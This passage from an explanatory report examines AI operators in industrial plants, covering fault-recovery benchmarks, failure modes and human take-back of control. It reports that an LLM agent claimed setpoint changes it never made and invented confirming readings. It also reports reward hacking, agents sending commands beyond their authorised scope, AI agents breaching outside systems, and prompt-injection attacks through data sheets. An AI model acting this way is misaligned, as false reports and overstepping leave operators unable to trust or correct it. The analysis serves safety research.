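They also tested planning, which is closer to what an operator does. They gave the LLM a map of up to 25 plant states and the permitted moves between them, and asked for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections, usually at the first attempt. The small LLaMA model succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps and often proposed routes it had been instructed to avoid. However, the maps were random and did not model a plant's physics. A standard search algorithm always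 finds the shortest route through such a map, so a perfect score on this test only matches ordinary software.

### Recovering from known faults

*From Detection to Action*, from June 2026, describes a harder test in two simulated plants. In a mixing unit with four tanks, the agents had to decide which pumps and valves to switch on after a fault. In a reactor with ordinary control loops, they had to choose new set values for temperature, level and inflow. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models:

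| Plant and fault | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 4/10 | 10/10 |

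The mixing unit's published totals, 51 and 60 out of 60, are slightly higher than these rows add up to. The five faults account for only 50 runs per model, so the totals probably include ten runs with no fault. Without those, GPT-4o-mini recovered from 82% of the mixing faults rather than 85%. In the reactor it managed 77%, against 93% for GPT-4.1-mini. (The paper's discussion credits the newer model with 100% in all scenarios, which overlooks its two failures on the fouled reactor.)

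A failure here means the LLM produced no acceptable plan within the permitted number of corrections. A fixed fallback then took over, so the simulated plant could still be running safely. A success could come after several rejected attempts. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections before its plan passed the checks, so its score of 10 out of 10 reflects the combined performance of the LLM and its validator.

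In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, but it often added extra ones. When the main pump was weakened, it chose the right equipment and then switched on the weakened pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it went wrong earlier, choosing a bypass although the normal route still worked. Corrections didn't reliably help. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, no run that needed a correction succeeded, because the LLM kept proposing set values that the simulation rejected.

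The successful recoveries from fouling look more like an operator's judgement. As deposits build up, the reactor loses heat more slowly and its temperature climbs even with the cooling valve fully open. The agent cut the inflow so that the reaction produced less heat, giving up some production to keep the reactor running.

Delays were tolerable for plants that change slowly. Each decision took 2 to 4 seconds, and a whole run, including simulations and checks, averaged 33 to 52 seconds. That would leave plenty of the ten minutes at the gas vessel. But the agents didn't have to find the fault, which would take an operator at the vessel most of that time. The researchers assumed that the monitoring software had already located it, since diagnosis typically needs broader evidence and stronger reasoning.

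The 93% isn't comparable with the rough estimate that an operator would fail one time in five at the vessel, because the agents, unlike the operator, knew what was wrong. Ten runs per fault are also too few to reveal a rare failure.

The tests also didn't include a conventional controller to compare the agents with. In Alhazmi's simulated runs, a fixed rule table kept the plant within its limits as often as the LLM agent did, and a similar table might do well on these faults too. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the LLM adds when the fault and its remedies are already known.

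### Agents and crews on the same faults

None of these studies tests an agent and a licensed crew on the same emergencies. Nuclear power would be a good field for this comparison because the Halden experiments have already recorded how crews handle simulated accidents. *From Detection to Action* cites work by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) on an agent for both normal and emergency operation of nuclear plants. Researchers could run such an agent on the Halden accidents and have the same experts grade the agent and the crews.

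A fair comparison would give the agent and the human crew the same information. Preferably neither would receive a label naming the fault, but if the agent does, the crew should too. The agent may also receive exact numbers directly from the simulator while people read them off a crowded display. That advantage is real if the agent would receive data the same way in the plant, but not if the simulator supplies values that no real instrument measures or readings without normal sensor errors.

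The clock has to keep running for both, because pausing it while the agent works hides the failures that delay would cause, as the heaters showed.

The faults should include rare ones that the agent's developers haven't seen, because routine upsets are where existing automation already does well. Somebody outside the development team should choose them, and replace them after each round so that developers can't tune the agent to the exam. Using the same faults for both sides makes the comparison more efficient, but it takes more of them than one might expect. Suppose a crew and an agent each face 40 faults. The crew fails on eight and the agent on six, including five on which both fail. The agent looks better, but the result depends on only four faults, three that defeated the crew alone and one that defeated the agent alone. If the two were equally good, the agent would win by at least that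 margin in

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}+\binom{4}{4}}{2^4}=\frac{5}{16}\approx31\%$$

of such splits. Forty faults would be far from enough to choose between them.

Finally, the people tested should be a whole crew. An operator can ask a supervisor for a second opinion or send a colleague to look at a valve, so testing one person alone at a screen would make operators look less reliable than they are. Colleagues won't always help, though, because crews also misunderstand each other and talk one another into mistakes.

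| Study | Information | Clock | Faults | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvell and colleagues | Same kind of exercises as trainees, without the radio work | Ran in real time | Hidden traffic conflicts, apparently reused for the second attempt | Instructors graded some trainee runs, but the paper gives no trainee scores |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, heaters | Temperatures and a description of the heaters | Ran on the real heaters, paused in simulation | One constant disturbance | None, only a PID controller |
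| *From Detection to Action* | Included the location of the fault | Researchers recorded the delay | Eight, all modelled in advance | None |

Bluebird comes closest to a fair comparison between AI agents and people, because people already take its exam and the same instructors can grade both. But the exam tests individual beginners on traffic conflicts. A refinery would need a similar exam for an experienced crew facing a fault that nobody on shift had seen before.

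## How can an AI operator fail?

Unfamiliar conditions are a common cause of failure for AI operators. A fault that nobody on shift has seen before is probably missing from the AI's training too. An AI operator can also fail in ordinary conditions. People and conventional controllers share many of these weaknesses, though not always to the same degree.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Suppose the gas vessel's reinforcement-learning controller was trained on pressures between 9 and 11 bar, and one day the pressure reaches 11.6 bar. Unless its designers have added a test for unfamiliar conditions, nothing will warn the operators that its valve setting is extrapolated from lower pressures and may be wrong.

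Training on a plant's past records avoids risky experiments on live equipment, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out. But records show only the results of actions that operators actually took. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling plant start-ups, says the key challenge is to estimate the value of everything else. The training can make these errors worse because it looks for the action with the highest estimate. Say that a familiar action is worth 1, which the records show accurately, and that 20 untried actions are all worth 0. If each of their estimates has an independent, normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking untried action will seem to be worth

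$$E\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{20})\right]\approx1.87.$$

The controller would then pick a worthless action over the good one about 97% of the time.

Researchers have developed methods to correct for this, with mixed results. *DiSA-IQL* (2025) compared several on a soft robot, training them on targets on one side and testing them on 500 targets that included some on the other side. The weakest, a well-known method called conservative Q-learning, reached its target in 33.2% of the tests. It was sometimes unstable even on familiar targets, so the unfamiliar targets may not explain all of its failures.

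A plant can also drift away from the AI's training data without any major fault. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a controller on real equipment, where the weather, load, machine performance and sensor calibration could all change over time. Its developers couldn't always predict which actions would break a limit, so they added hand-written rules to reduce violations.

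LLMs have trained on so much text that it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to them, but they usually lack knowledge of the particular plant. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested LLM agents on tasks based on the records of a Korean plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Giving the agents a written description of the equipment raised the share of trials in which they avoided the most tempting mistake from 60.5% to 80.2%. The share rose by 45 to 70 percentage points on the three tasks whose answers were in the description, but changed by +13 and −3 points on two tasks about past incidents whose lessons were not in it. The agents could also search the plant's operating journal, but did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

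Conventional control loops also perform badly outside the conditions engineers tuned them for, but engineers can at least calculate how the loops will behave there. People make more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions too, but a human operator who can't make sense of the readings may realise it and shut the plant down.

### A reward that leaves something out

A controller can cause trouble in familiar conditions by doing exactly what its reward encourages. Suppose that gas leaves the vessel in proportion to the pressure, so that running at 11.8 bar instead of 10 gives 18% more throughput. Engineers reward the controller for throughput, and count each shutdown at 12 bar as one day's lost production. Over a year with $n$ shutdowns, running at 11.8 bar scores better than running at 10 without any if

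$$1.18\,(365-n)>365,$$

which holds for up to 55 shutdowns. The controller could trip the plant every week and still come out ahead.

Running at 11.8 bar is dangerous even if shutdowns are rare. If the inlet valve sticks and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, the vessel reaches 12 bar in two minutes, compared with 20 minutes if it starts at 10 bar. The alarm at 11 bar would also be on all the time, so the operator couldn't use it to detect a fault. If the engineers penalised alarms, the controller would probably settle just below 11 bar instead.

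A better reward would put a price on the lost margin, for example

$$r=\frac{P}{10}-w\max(0,\,P-10.2),$$

where $P$ is the pressure in bar and $w$ a weight that the engineers choose. Each extra bar adds 0.1 to the first term, so the penalty works only if $w$ is greater than 0.1. At 0.08, the controller would still run close to the limit. Someone at the plant has to decide how much production the margin is worth, because the training can't.

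*Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a newsletter post, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem at a refinery. A controller stays within all equipment limits but produces 1 to 2% more by running very close to them, until a small upset pushes the unit past them. The post says many existing advanced control systems already tend to operate this way. Adding more safety limits wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent can satisfy all of its safety constraints and still exploit a reward that misses the real objective (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, 2026).

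The documented cases are mostly from games and simulations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for points circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets. It scored 20% more than human players on average but never finished the race. Using human judgement as the reward can also fail. When people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand had grasped an object, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object instead. Operators who approve a plant controller's actions from a screen could make a similar mistake if the screen doesn't show the safety margin.

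Human operators too neglect safety margins for the sake of production, as the staff did at the plant where they got used to bypassing safeguards. But a human operator usually knows about goals that nobody wrote down, such as not wearing out the valves.

### False reports and changing answers

An LLM produces text that is likely to follow from what it has read, so it can write "I have raised the setpoint" without having sent the command.

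Joo and Kim also let agents change setpoints on the live plant. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of 14 runs, but in at least four runs they reported changes they hadn't made. One agent reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it sent no commands, and it invented readings to confirm four of them. It twice found that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

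An AI operator can make factual claims that the data it has just received doesn't support. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run were unsupported. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, 4% to 19% were. Giving GLM-5.2 fresh readings each time, and asking again when it didn't use its tools, seemed to reduce the problem, but those runs were also shorter.

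A false report could do a lot of harm at a shift change, when the next crew needs to know what the agent has already tried. An agent's report can be even less reliable than the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed only that a command to close a valve had been sent, while the valve was stuck open. The agent may report an action for which it sent no command at all.

LLMs can also change their minds for no good reason. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) sent identical prompts to seven recent LLMs twice, because the answer can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. He then added a diagnosis from a conventional machine-learning program. On faults in a simulated chemical plant, the results were:

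| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 64.7% |
| LLMs that saw the program's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| The program alone | 83.3% |

A plant would have done better using the program's answer alone. When the program was right and the LLM wrong, the LLM kept its wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases. When the LLM was right and the program wrong, the LLM gave up its correct answer in 15 of 99. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the program's corrections, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them but also gave up three-quarters of its correct answers when the program was wrong. Kim deliberately chose a program that made enough mistakes to study, so the results could differ with another program.

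A wrong diagnosis can shut down a plant, though it doesn't always matter. Alhazmi's agents tripped the simulated plant in three of 156 runs. In one, an LLM set to reason only briefly mistook a change in the feed's composition for a sticking valve. The same LLM diagnosed the problem correctly when it had more time to reason. In the second, another agent drained a vessel by intervening in a disturbance that would have settled by itself. In the third, an agent made the correct diagnosis and then dropped it for a wrong one. The validator accepted the commands in all three runs. Each command was acceptable by itself, but together they caused a trip, much as MCAS's repeated movements added up.

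The agents intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the plant needed no help, though this caused a trip only once. Compared with basic control alone, they still prevented far more trips than they caused.

People also misdiagnose faults and contradict themselves. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent that falsely reports completing steps to a person under pressure to say everything is done. It considers LLM agents less stable than people, because a small change in the input can produce a very different response. A conventional controller has neither problem.

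### Actions outside the authorised scope

In Joo and Kim's live runs, each agent was allowed to change only one setpoint, but the researchers didn't tell it which. Separate safety software blocked 25 of the agents' 61 commands, 15 because they were for other setpoints. The agents could discover the limits only by having commands blocked, so they weren't disobeying. But an agent will evidently try other equipment that seems useful for its goal, so something outside the agent has to enforce the limits.

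In 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation in cases at Anthropic (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026) and in one at OpenAI (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

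We can learn very little about narrow plant controllers from these incidents. The AI at Yokkaichi can only turn readings into positions for two valves, so it could set those valves badly but couldn't break into another company's computers.

They matter much more for an LLM agent in a refinery, especially one that can write code or use the company's network. Telling such an agent to stay within its scope is not enough. Alhazmi's agents choose from a fixed list of actions that doesn't include moving a valve directly. A list like this removes most of the risk, as long as the agent has no other way to control the equipment.

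People exceed their authority as well, for example by bypassing an interlock. A conventional controller can't, because it can send signals only to the equipment engineers have connected it to.

### False readings and hidden instructions

An attacker can also make an AI operator fail, for example by altering the pressure signal from a vessel so that it reads low. This has the same effect as a faulty sensor but can be harder to detect, because the attacker may be able to alter several readings so that they agree. Conventional controllers are just as vulnerable, and so are people who look only at the display, but people can send a colleague to read a gauge on the vessel.

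Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked reinforcement-learning controllers with false data and blocked signals, and found that the design of the reward affected how well they coped. The most resilient controllers earned their reward by reducing

$$V_k=e_k^2+\lambda I_k^2,$$

where $e_k$ is the present error, $I_k$ the error accumulated so far and $\lambda$ a weight. Simpler rewards made training faster but the controllers less robust. One of the paper's measures of resilience is rather odd, however. It is based on

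$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error after recovery}}{\text{average squared error before the attack}},$$

which gives zero to a controller that returns exactly to its earlier performance. And no reward can help a controller find the true pressure if all the readings it gets are false.

LLM agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that this works because an LLM can't reliably tell instructions it should obey from untrusted content. The operator's request and a supplier's data sheet both reach the LLM as text, so an instruction hidden in the data sheet can affect the commands the agent sends as well as what it writes.

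Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested this on LLMs preparing industrial documents, such as hazard summaries for chemicals and maintenance orders. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, with rates from 10.7% for a version of Claude Sonnet to 89.7% for a small Qwen model. Instructions to change a fact were the most effective. They worked on Claude Sonnet 45% of the time, although it resisted nearly all the other kinds. Watson and colleagues think these instructions work because correcting a fact looks like a normal request. At the vessel, a false note that the pressure sensor reads 1 bar too high could lead an agent to dismiss a real alarm.

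The 65.1% probably overstates the risk from documents. In half the trials, the instruction was at the end of the prompt, where a user might put a genuine correction. Instructions hidden in the documents still succeeded 57.0% of the time. The documents were also artificial, and none of the LLMs was controlling a plant. People believe false documents too, but they are unlikely to mistake a line in a data sheet for a supervisor's order.

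Each link to an outside network gives an attacker another possible way to alter the readings, plant false text or send commands. If the LLM runs on a supplier's servers, an attacker can also disable the agent by blocking the connection. Joo and Kim note that companies often keep plant data on their own networks, and that developers are building agents on open-weight models that can run on site. Running the model on site reduces the exposure to outside networks, but 84% to 90% of the attacks succeeded against the three small open-weight models in Watson and colleagues' test. Those models were fairly old, so their size may not be why the attacks succeeded. A company that moves its agent on site for security should check that the new model isn't easier to fool than the old one.

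### The same fault in every plant

Plants that use the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose 40 plants face the same upset, and each has a 1% chance of mishandling it. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail is about 6 in a trillion. If they run identical controllers that all succeed or all fail together, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.4 in both cases, so one plant's failure rate isn't enough to estimate the risk of many plants failing at once.

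Copies of an LLM agent would fall somewhere in between, because they don't always give the same answer. For $n$ plants that each fail with probability $p$, the variance in the number of failures $N$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two plants. With 40 plants, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost five times as large as it would be if the plants were independent.

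The plants would fail together only if something triggered the fault in all of them at once. The trigger could be a faulty update, a cold spell across a region or a false document sent to every customer. There appears to be no public record of this happening with AI in process plants.

Using different models would help if they failed in different situations. Alhazmi's three trips each occurred in a different scenario, which is encouraging, but three is very few. Watson and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because instructions to change a fact succeeded nearly every time on most models, and every time on GPT-4o.

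Conventional controllers that run the same software also share its faults. People with the same training can share a misconception, but their experience varies more. But a common model also allows the supplier to correct a fault in every plant at once.

### How the failures compare

| Failure | Reinforcement-learning controller | LLM agent | Conventional controller | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
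| Unfamiliar conditions | Acts anyway, often without warning | May lack knowledge of the particular plant | Can perform badly, but predictably | Make more mistakes, but may realise they are lost |
| Goal that omits something | Exploits the omission | Can follow incomplete instructions too literally | Affects optimising controllers; simple loops just hold a set value | Can put production first, but often know the unwritten goals |
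| False reports | Makes no reports | Can report actions it never took | Makes no reports, though its indicators can mislead | Sometimes, especially under pressure |
| Inconsistent answers | Usually gives the same output for the same input | Can answer the same prompt differently | Gives the same output for the same input and internal state | Vary from person to person and day to day |
| Actions outside its scope | Limited to the outputs it has | Possible if its tools allow it | Limited to the outputs it has | Possible, such as bypassing an interlock |
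| False sensor data | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable, but can check on site |
| Instructions hidden in text | Not affected if it reads only numbers | Vulnerable | Not affected | Can believe false text, but rarely take it for an order |
| Same fault in many plants | In every copy | In every copy, though answers may vary | In every copy | Partly, through shared training |

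## Can people supervise an AI operator and take back control?

When an AI operator makes a mistake, companies usually count on a person to notice and take over. This return of control to a person, called take-back, sometimes works. The day before the 2018 Lion Air crash, a crew regained control by cutting power to the stabilizer motor. But people often have to take over when they are least prepared, and a better AI can leave them even less prepared.

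### Why better automation leaves a harder job

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

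Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine running. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

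Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an AI operator returns control 12 times a year, and the staff mishandle 2% of those take-backs. An improved AI returns control only once a year, but the staff are now out of practice and get only the hardest case, so they mishandle 20%. The expected number of mishandled take-backs per year goes from

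$$12\times0.02=0.24\quad\text{to}\quad1\times0.20=0.20.$$

The AI returns control to staff a twelfth as often as before, but the number of mishandled take-backs falls by only 17% because staff mishandle a larger share of them. If that share were 30% instead of 20%, there would be more mishandled take-backs than before.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't prove that this happens, and airlines' accident rate fell while they automated a great deal. But a company can't assume its plant is safer because people take back control less often, without checking how well they do it when they have to. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, which could reduce the savings a company expected to make on staff.

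She also warned that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand. Yokkaichi's operators still have that experience, but their successors won't.

### Attention, awareness, trust and skill

Supervision can break down in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The supervisor may stop paying attention. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) had captains fly a simulated Airbus A320 in cruise while the co-pilot slept beside them. Two captains did this for the full two and a half hours. Their average sleepiness rating rose from 5 to 8 in the first half hour, on a nine-point scale where 7 or more counts as high. They had arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep and weren't allowed coffee, so a rested operator would probably do better.

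Even an alert supervisor may lack situation awareness, the knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will probably do next. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Regaining control of a refinery unit will probably take longer, because the operator has to find out which pumps are running, what the AI has changed and why.

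People can also trust a system too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Loss of skill shows once the AI is turned off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different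 times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

None of these people was running a plant, where the effects may be larger or smaller. Still, the examples suggest why a single remedy won't be enough, since talking with a colleague can keep an operator awake through the night but won't restore a skill the operator last used two years ago.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The following times, in UTC, come from the final report (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigators:

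| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice has blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes the controls, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings. The aircraft is climbing steeply. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The co-pilot at the controls keeps pulling the nose up. |
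| About 2:11:10 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The co-pilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the Atlantic. Everyone on board dies. |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The aircraft's computers treated the angle reading as invalid when the measured speed was very low, so the stall warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the crew correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

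The left-hand display showed the correct speed again after only 29 seconds, and the pilots could probably have kept the aircraft flying until then by holding the nose and engine power roughly where they had been. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept the aircraft under control, so taking back control in these conditions was difficult but possible.

The co-pilots were awake and had enough flying hours, but the BEA found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. The loss of data had also switched off the aircraft's protection against stalling, so they had to work out what had failed while flying an aircraft that behaved differently from usual. According to the BEA, the crew never formally identified the stall. The captain had even less chance of doing so, because he came back a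 minute and a half into the emergency and had to work out what had happened from displays that no longer made sense.

### Leaving one pilot alone

The experiment with the sleeping co-pilots was part of a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot rest during cruise while the other flew alone. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. (The abbreviations stand for extended minimum-crew operations and single-pilot operations.) The proposed arrangement resembles a plant where one operator supervises an AI overnight while a colleague sleeps on call.

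For three of the five crews in the A320 experiment, the researchers announced 67 minutes into the rest period that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the co-pilot. A simulated engine fire started three minutes later. These crews pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose co-pilots had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three woken co-pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

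This similarity in speed is only mildly reassuring. Fischer and colleagues point out that grogginess after sleep generally affects accuracy more than speed, and that the co-pilots had woken from light sleep. The crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the co-pilot had missed so much of the flight. One captain slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up. Several captains thought they had briefly nodded off themselves, and one suggested that the exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken.

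Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an A350 simulator. Each crew faced a passenger whose illness got worse and, in a separate run, the failure of two hydraulic systems. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside, awake. In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport before the captain was officially back on duty, and four of those choices were later corrected. One first officer chose a closed airport and realised this only when he explained his decision to the captain. Another put off the decision and continued towards Iceland, away from airports in Britain, although the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

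The procedure barred captains from acting or helping to make decisions for their first 15 minutes back, to allow for grogginess. The captains didn't fully comply in 11 of the 18 runs. They hadn't been asleep, so the wait probably seemed pointless, but Zon and Roelen expect that pilots would often break such a rule in a real emergency too. Zon and Roelen allow for up to 35 minutes of grogginess, based on earlier sleep research rather than the two experiments.

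A second pilot also notices if the first becomes ill. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s. Thirty-two cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. In all 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no device that could match a person at noticing this.

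They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". That is weaker than a finding that one pilot is less safe. The experiments couldn't have measured a modest difference in either direction, because they involved only 14 crews and none flew the same scenarios with both pilots on duty throughout. The manufacturers said their aircraft would have systems to monitor the lone pilot, but made the question harder to settle by giving no details of how these worked or how well they detected incapacitation.

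The study was also based on current cockpits and did not test an AI co-pilot. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants a "smart cockpit" developed before it considers single-pilot flights. EASA doesn't expect to decide on rules for smaller crews until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that developers are already demonstrating AI systems for the cockpit. An AI that checked a lone pilot's decisions might have caught the diversion to the closed airport, but it would also be another system that a tired pilot could trust too much.

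### Keeping people able to take over

One remedy for fading skill is to run the plant by hand regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period in every shift. This needn't reduce the AI's savings much. Suppose a plant has five crews, and each runs a column without its AI for one eight-hour shift every four weeks. That is 5 shifts out of 84, so a 40% steam saving like Yokkaichi's would fall to about 38%. But most of this practice would take place on quiet days, because a sensible manager wouldn't switch off the AI during an upset to train people. The Air France co-pilots had thousands of flying hours, but few if any of those hours had prepared them to fly by hand at 35,000 feet without a reliable speed reading.

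Operators can practise handling faults in a simulator, though Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Drills with the AI switched off can also reveal problems that a training course may miss. The crew may find that the software that ranked their alarms has gone too, or that a junior operator has never run the unit without the AI. Managers can time how long the crew takes to hold the unit steady within its limits, against a target of, say, 30 minutes.

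A more demanding proposal would make a plant prove that its people can run it for 72 hours without AI. The plant would write down when to switch the AI off, such as when sensor data is corrupted, pressure is close to the shutdown limit or an operator suspects that something is wrong. The operator at the console could switch it off without asking a manager. Afterwards, the AI would only give advice until staff had found the cause and checked the repair.

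This proposal is attractive because a plant can fail the test, whereas almost any plant can write "human in the loop" in a policy. Seventy-two hours is easier to justify for an electricity grid or an air traffic centre, which has to keep running, than for a refinery, which can shut down. But if a refinery's only alternative to the AI is a shutdown, managers will be tempted to leave the AI in control even when they doubt it.

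Staffing rules can ensure that someone is there to help. They should be based on the worst hour of a shift rather than the average one, because a company that looked only at the quiet hours would conclude that one person was enough. At one point in the A320 simulator, the captains who stayed alone for the full period rated their workload 1 out of 5, the lowest possible rating. During the engine fire, the average rating for all the pilots was 3.9.

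A plant may also come to depend on having a smaller crew. Pilots in the A350 study worried that airlines would use the rest periods to schedule longer flights, and that a flight might then not reach its destination if the captain had to be woken early. Similarly, a plant that cuts its night shift because the AI does most of the work could have too few people to run it with the AI switched off.

Rules also have to be enforced. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the US regulator is ending exemptions that let one pilot fly jets certified for two. The regulator found incomplete training records and falsified checks, and it withdrew or refused to extend 13 of 14 exemptions in one category. It also found that these jets had about twice the accident rate of some other Citation models, but both groups were flying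 with a single pilot, so the comparison can't show how much a second pilot helps.

Earlier warnings give people time to understand the situation. In the A350 experiment, first officers who called the captain back when they expected the passenger's illness to become a problem had a lower workload than those who waited. The pilots wanted clear criteria for when to call, since a vague rule leaves a junior officer unsure whether a problem is serious enough to wake the captain.

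Bainbridge noticed that an automatic system can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The gas vessel's pressure loop may hide the stuck inlet valve in this way. A plant could require the AI to alert the operator once the outlet valve is more than 80% open, whatever the pressure. But if the threshold is too low, the operator will learn to ignore the alert.

### When there isn't enough time

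All of these remedies assume that the person has time to act. For the gas vessel, take-back can work only if

$$\frac{P_{\text{trip}}-P_{\text{alarm}}}{dP/dt}>t_{\text{catch up}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{act}}.$$

With the stuck inlet valve, the time available is ten minutes. An operator who has been running the vessel by hand might need eight minutes to diagnose the fault and one to act, which leaves a minute to spare. A supervisor who first needs three minutes to find out what the AI has been doing would be two minutes too late. If the pressure rose five times as fast, there would be only two minutes, and neither of them could act in time. A colleague on call who needed 35 minutes to wake up properly would be too late in either case.

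The AI can also use up the time a person needs to respond. If it spends six of the ten available minutes trying its own corrections, the human operator has only four left. An AI operator therefore needs a rule for handing over control while a person still has time to act, and the rule has to allow for the slowest person likely to be on shift.

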